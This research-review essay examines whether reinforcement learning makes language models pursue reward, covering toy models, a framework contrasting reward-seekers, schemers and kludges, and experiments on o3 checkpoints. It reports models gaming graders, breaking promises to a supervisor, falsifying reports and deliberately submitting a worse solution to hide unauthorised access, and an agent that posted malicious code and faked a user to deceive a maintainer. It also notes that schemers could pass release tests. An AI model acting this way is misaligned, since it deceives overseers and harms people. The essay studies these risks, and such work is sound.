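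REINFORCE favours the switching policy because it earns more. If developers then freeze the parameters, the network still adapts in each new round, using payouts to choose its next action. In harder versions, the levers swap without warning and sometimes fail at random, so the best policy must keep estimating which lever is currently better. Although REINFORCE does no planning itself, here it trains a network that behaves much like a planner.

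The example proves this is possible, but it is little evidence of how often it happens in language models. The network follows whatever payouts appear in its input, so it would follow false ones if someone displayed them after training. A language model's input usually doesn't include its reward while it writes, although a coding agent that runs tests receives something close to it.

*Physics of RL* (2026) presents a toy model of when training should favour reasoning about reward. In each response, the language model either reasons about reward or uses task-specific methods. Both approaches improve with practice, and the improvement partly carries over to similar tasks. Training can favour reasoning about reward if that approach works better at the start or improves faster.

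Variety in the training tasks should favor reasoning about reward, because working out what the grader wants is useful on every task, while a trick for one puzzle may be useless for the next. Suppose practice on one task carries over to every other task at a tenth of its strength. With 100 tasks, reasoning about reward on each one is reinforced 1 + 99 × 0.1 = 10.9 times as strongly as it would be with a single task. A trick that doesn't carry over gets no such boost. In the toy model, the rarer reasoning about reward is at the start, the more varied the tasks have to be before it becomes dominant.

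This is a hypothesis, and the post proposes testing it on language models. One commenter noted that the toy model ignores any downside of thinking about the grader. The commenter also pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well between tasks too, so reward-seeking isn't the only thing that is useful across many tasks.

### Motives that earn the same reward

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) puts the arguments on both sides into one framework. A pattern of computation inside a model gains influence if it causes behaviour that leads training to strengthen that pattern. One judges how well a motive would survive training by asking how well a capable AI with that motive would score.

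Their example is a coding agent that earns reward for passing tests and for a high score from a reward model. Three kinds of motive could earn the maximum:

- A reward-seeker wants a high reward on the current task.
- A schemer wants something later, such as long-term power, and scores well so that it keeps its influence after training.
- A kludge is a mixture of narrower motives, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model, that together produce the same actions.

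*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* describes a thought experiment in which alien scientists train a captive human to predict alien text, and operate on the human's brain after each wrong answer. If the scientists leave the answer key in view, the captive may copy from it and score almost perfectly. The captive, who resembles the schemer, doesn't value the score and only wants the surgery to end.

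An agent that does what its developers intend scores as well as agents with other motives only if the grader is right. When a test is wrong, as with the verifier errors in the previous section, the intended behaviour fails it, and the update favours motives that would have led the agent to pass.

Whether training selects for a motive can also depend on what the agent can do. Suppose an agent wants to raise the reward recorded in a log file, but the training program uses a separate copy of that number. If the agent edits the file, the edit brings no reinforcement. If it can't edit the file, its best option is to pass the tests, which raises both numbers, so training strengthens the motive.

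Several motives can earn the same reward, so Mallen and Shlegeris use other considerations to judge which one a model is likely to acquire. A vast number of long-term goals could motivate scheming, which makes it seem more likely. But a reward-seeker can skip reasoning about the distant future, which makes it faster, and a kludge of habits may be faster still. Nobody knows how much weight each consideration deserves, so the framework is more useful for listing possible motives than for choosing between them.

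Real models also fall well short of the maximum reward. Mallen and Shlegeris think many never learn certain high-reward hacks because they never sample them during training, and so stay closer to their pretrained behaviour. A later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the framework leaves out what happens when an AI reflects on its own motives.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

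An experiment can separate some of these motives by changing what a model believes its grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This is broader than Turner's notion, since the grader can be a monitor during normal use and the model doesn't have to tamper with anything.

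Describing the grader in the prompt gives confusing results, because a model pursuing reward can give opposite answers depending on which grader it thinks is real. In one case, a user asked a training checkpoint of OpenAI's o3 for a random odd number, while metadata showed a grader that rewarded even numbers. The checkpoint answered 4. In other cases, models guessed that the setup was a test and sided with the user because they expected the real grader to reward that.

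Højmark and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, as Jose and Stastny did. They trained two copies of each model, one on documents describing a grader that preferred one style of code and users who preferred another, and the other on documents with those preferences swapped. The conflict matters because a model that learns only the grader's preference may assume that users share it.

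The researchers then compared how often the two copies used a given style. They measured the difference in log-odds, where the log-odds of a rate p is log(p / (1 − p)), so that they could still detect changes in rates near 0 or 100%.

They tested honesty in the same way. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using it. For one copy, the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. For the other copy, they said the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

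| o3 checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it learned from the documents as it did in the 87% condition, so the documents mainly made it honest when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern.

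The researchers compared four checkpoints from the run on code style. The grader's preferences influenced the model more as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. When the documents set two of those other parties against each other, the difference in their influence changed comparatively little, so training didn't just make the model more responsive to any authority it had read about. The growth in the grader's influence was clear on some kinds of task and uncertain on others, and all the evidence comes from a single training run without safety training.

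Two models that had learned to cheat on tests, trained independently by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also became more sensitive to the grader. The average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating tricks, so gpt-oss-120b, at least, seems to have learned something broader than those tricks.

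To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three models, each to please a different party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). The method mostly identified the right party. But on three of the four kinds of task, the model trained to please users appeared to lean slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that model, which had favoured the grader to begin with. Even so, changes between checkpoints are more trustworthy than any single score. A score near zero would be hard to interpret, because the documents needed a lot of adjustment before they reliably affected behaviour.

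These results support the claim that training can make a model act on its beliefs about reward, but they don't meet Turner's conditions. The late checkpoint usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though that left the task unfinished and the documents said OpenAI's leadership wanted it done. This looks like choosing reward over the task, but a model may have other reasons to keep a promise, and the checkpoint didn't try to alter the reward signal.

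### Written reasoning and internal activations

Models sometimes write about their graders unprompted. OpenAI researchers reported in 2026 that such reasoning became more common during part of o3's training, in games and in tests of ability and alignment. They call it metagaming, meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario in the prompt. According to a comment on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two training checkpoints, perhaps because it had since received safety training. That training may have removed the tendency or only hidden it.

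A model's written reasoning is weak evidence of its motives. As Turner notes, a model that writes "to get higher reward, I should do X" may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, or echoing text about AI. It may also want reward as a means to something else, or for its own sake. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* is sceptical of the published transcripts. It also quotes statements from the original research that metagaming causes no harm in itself and that successful reward hacking stayed very rare in the same period.

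Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers. It then submitted a deliberately worse solution, reasoning that a perfect score would look suspicious. A model that wanted only the highest immediate score would have had no reason to do this, unless it expected to lose the reward if someone noticed the unauthorised access.

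Researchers can also look for a representation of the grader inside the network and suppress it. When Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. The representation was therefore affecting what the model did, even when its written reasoning never mentioned a grader. But the system card describes the effects as mostly superficial, such as changes in style and presentation, according to passages quoted in the comments on *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, an online summary of the study by Højmark and colleagues. Suppressing the representation caused no serious increase in misaligned behaviour.

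### Observations that would separate the motives

A model that games its grader does not necessarily desire reward. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports the concern that training gives models an incentive to score highly instead of helping people, and says they are learning to game the grading. Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of reinforcement learning from human feedback, warned in a November 2026 lecture of a high risk of AI takeover within three years.

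Christiano's example was a Claude agent in a safety evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. To complete a challenge, it posted malicious code on GitHub, a site where programmers share software, then created a fake user to persuade the project's maintainer that the code was reasonable. An agent that cared only about finishing the challenge, not reward, could have done the same, but the behaviour is dangerous either way. In *Paul Christiano*, an interview published the same month, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacks will help for only the next few generations of models.

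To tell the motives apart, researchers need situations in which they lead to different actions. One is to change what the model believes about the grader while keeping the developer's wishes fixed. Another is what Mallen and Shlegeris call an honest test, in which developers credibly offer the model a high reward for doing something harmful. The model knows that if it accepts, they will try to train the tendency out of it. The likely responses are:

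| Motive | The grader's preference changes | Honest test |
|---|---|---|
| Do what the developer intends | Ignores the change | Refuses |
| A habit of gaming certain tests | Mostly keeps the habit | Depends on the habit |
| Reward on the current task | Follows the grader | Accepts |
| A long-term goal, protected by scoring well | Follows the grader while training continues | Refuses |

Neither test alone is enough to identify a schemer, because a schemer refuses the harmful offer like a well-behaved model and follows the grader like a reward-seeker. If a model refuses the offer but follows the grader against its developer's wishes, there is reason to suspect it of scheming. Both tests depend on the model believing what it is told. A schemer that understands its situation poorly may also reveal itself by accepting the offer.

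Removing the grader altogether may not show whether a model pursues reward. Mallen and Shlegeris expect that a reward-seeker may keep acting as if it were in training, in case it is.

Testing Turner's prediction requires a different choice, in which the model can either finish a task for no reward or leave it undone and be rewarded. Researchers could adapt the invented documents to describe a grader that gives full marks to an empty file when the user needs a working program. If a model with ordinary training usually submitted the empty file, across many kinds of task, neither a wish to solve the task nor a habit of passing tests would explain it. Turner's last condition would still require a separate test that gave the model a realistic opportunity to change the reward signal.

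Developers who use such tests to decide which models to release also affect which motives the released models have. Rejecting every model that accepts the harmful offer removes reward-seekers but lets through schemers that know enough to refuse.
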